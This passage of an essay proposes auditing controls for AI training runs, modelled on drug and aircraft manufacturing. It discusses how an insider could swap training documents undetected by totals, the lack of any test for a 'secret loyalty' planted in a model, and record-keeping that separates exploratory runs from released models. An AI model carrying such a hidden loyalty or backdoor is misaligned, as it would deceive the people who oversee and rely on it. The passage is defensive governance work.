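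Neither total would reveal a substitution. A dishonest tablet maker could replace some of the active ingredient with the same weight of chalk, and the yield would still be correct. An insider could likewise replace 250 documents with 250 others of equal length. A chemist would find the chalk by testing a tablet, and an auditor would have to find the documents by checking hashes against the manifest or replaying the altered steps.

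### What makes a training run different

A medicine maker sets its ranges after many batches have shown how far each setting can move before quality suffers. An AI company trains a leading model only once. It can estimate safe ranges from smaller models and earlier generations, but the new model may behave differently. The proposed range of 15 to 25 per cent for code is a guess about what researchers will want, and there is no evidence that every mix within it is equally safe.

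Changing the data mix without an amendment is tolerable, as long as the auditor can search every document in it. Doing the same with rewards would be much riskier, because a small change in one signal's weight can reverse which answer scores higher. The master record should therefore require an amendment for any change to reward weights, even though this will annoy researchers who adjust them often.

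An AI company's models are also harder to inspect than these products. Medicine makers can dissolve a tablet and measure its contents. Airbus Helicopters can compare its network's weight estimate with a helicopter's known weight, and the maker of a stroke detector can count the strokes it misses. An auditor has no comparable test for a secret loyalty in a model. The FDA can approve retraining in advance partly because the new version must pass a final test before it reaches patients. Without an equally good test, an AI company has to limit what goes into the model, and an auditor has to examine those inputs more closely than a drug inspector would.

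Researchers might object that the scheme assumes they know in advance what they will do, when much of their work is trying things that fail. A rule that required two signatures for every idea would slow them down, and people who have to sign hundreds of forms soon stop reading them.

But these industries apply their strictest controls to what they release, not to exploration. A chemist doesn't need a master production record to try a new compound in a flask. Since 2008, the FDA has exempted most medicines made for the earliest human trials from its detailed manufacturing regulations, though they must still meet a more general legal standard. Aircraft engineers can write prototype code without a change control board. An AI company could let its researchers try any dataset or reward they liked, and require the full procedure only for runs that contribute to a model it releases or uses internally.

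The difficulty is that an AI experiment can become the product. Once a chemist has found a good process, the company makes the medicine again under controlled conditions instead of selling what was in the flask. An AI company that likes the result of an exploratory run will want to keep the weights, because repeating the run could cost millions of dollars. It can keep them only if software has recorded the run from the start, much as Marin opens a public record before each experiment.

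For the later stages of training, the company could also do what the medicine maker does. Researchers would experiment freely until they had a recipe they liked, write it down as a master record, and run it again from the last declared checkpoint. If the company spent as much on these stages as DeepSeek did, one clean repetition would add at least a tenth of the cost of pretraining. In return, nothing from the exploratory runs would reach the released model unless someone had written it into the recipe. The repeated run might be slightly worse than the best experiment, and researchers would be tempted to release the experiment instead. The company should decide before either run begins whether to allow that.
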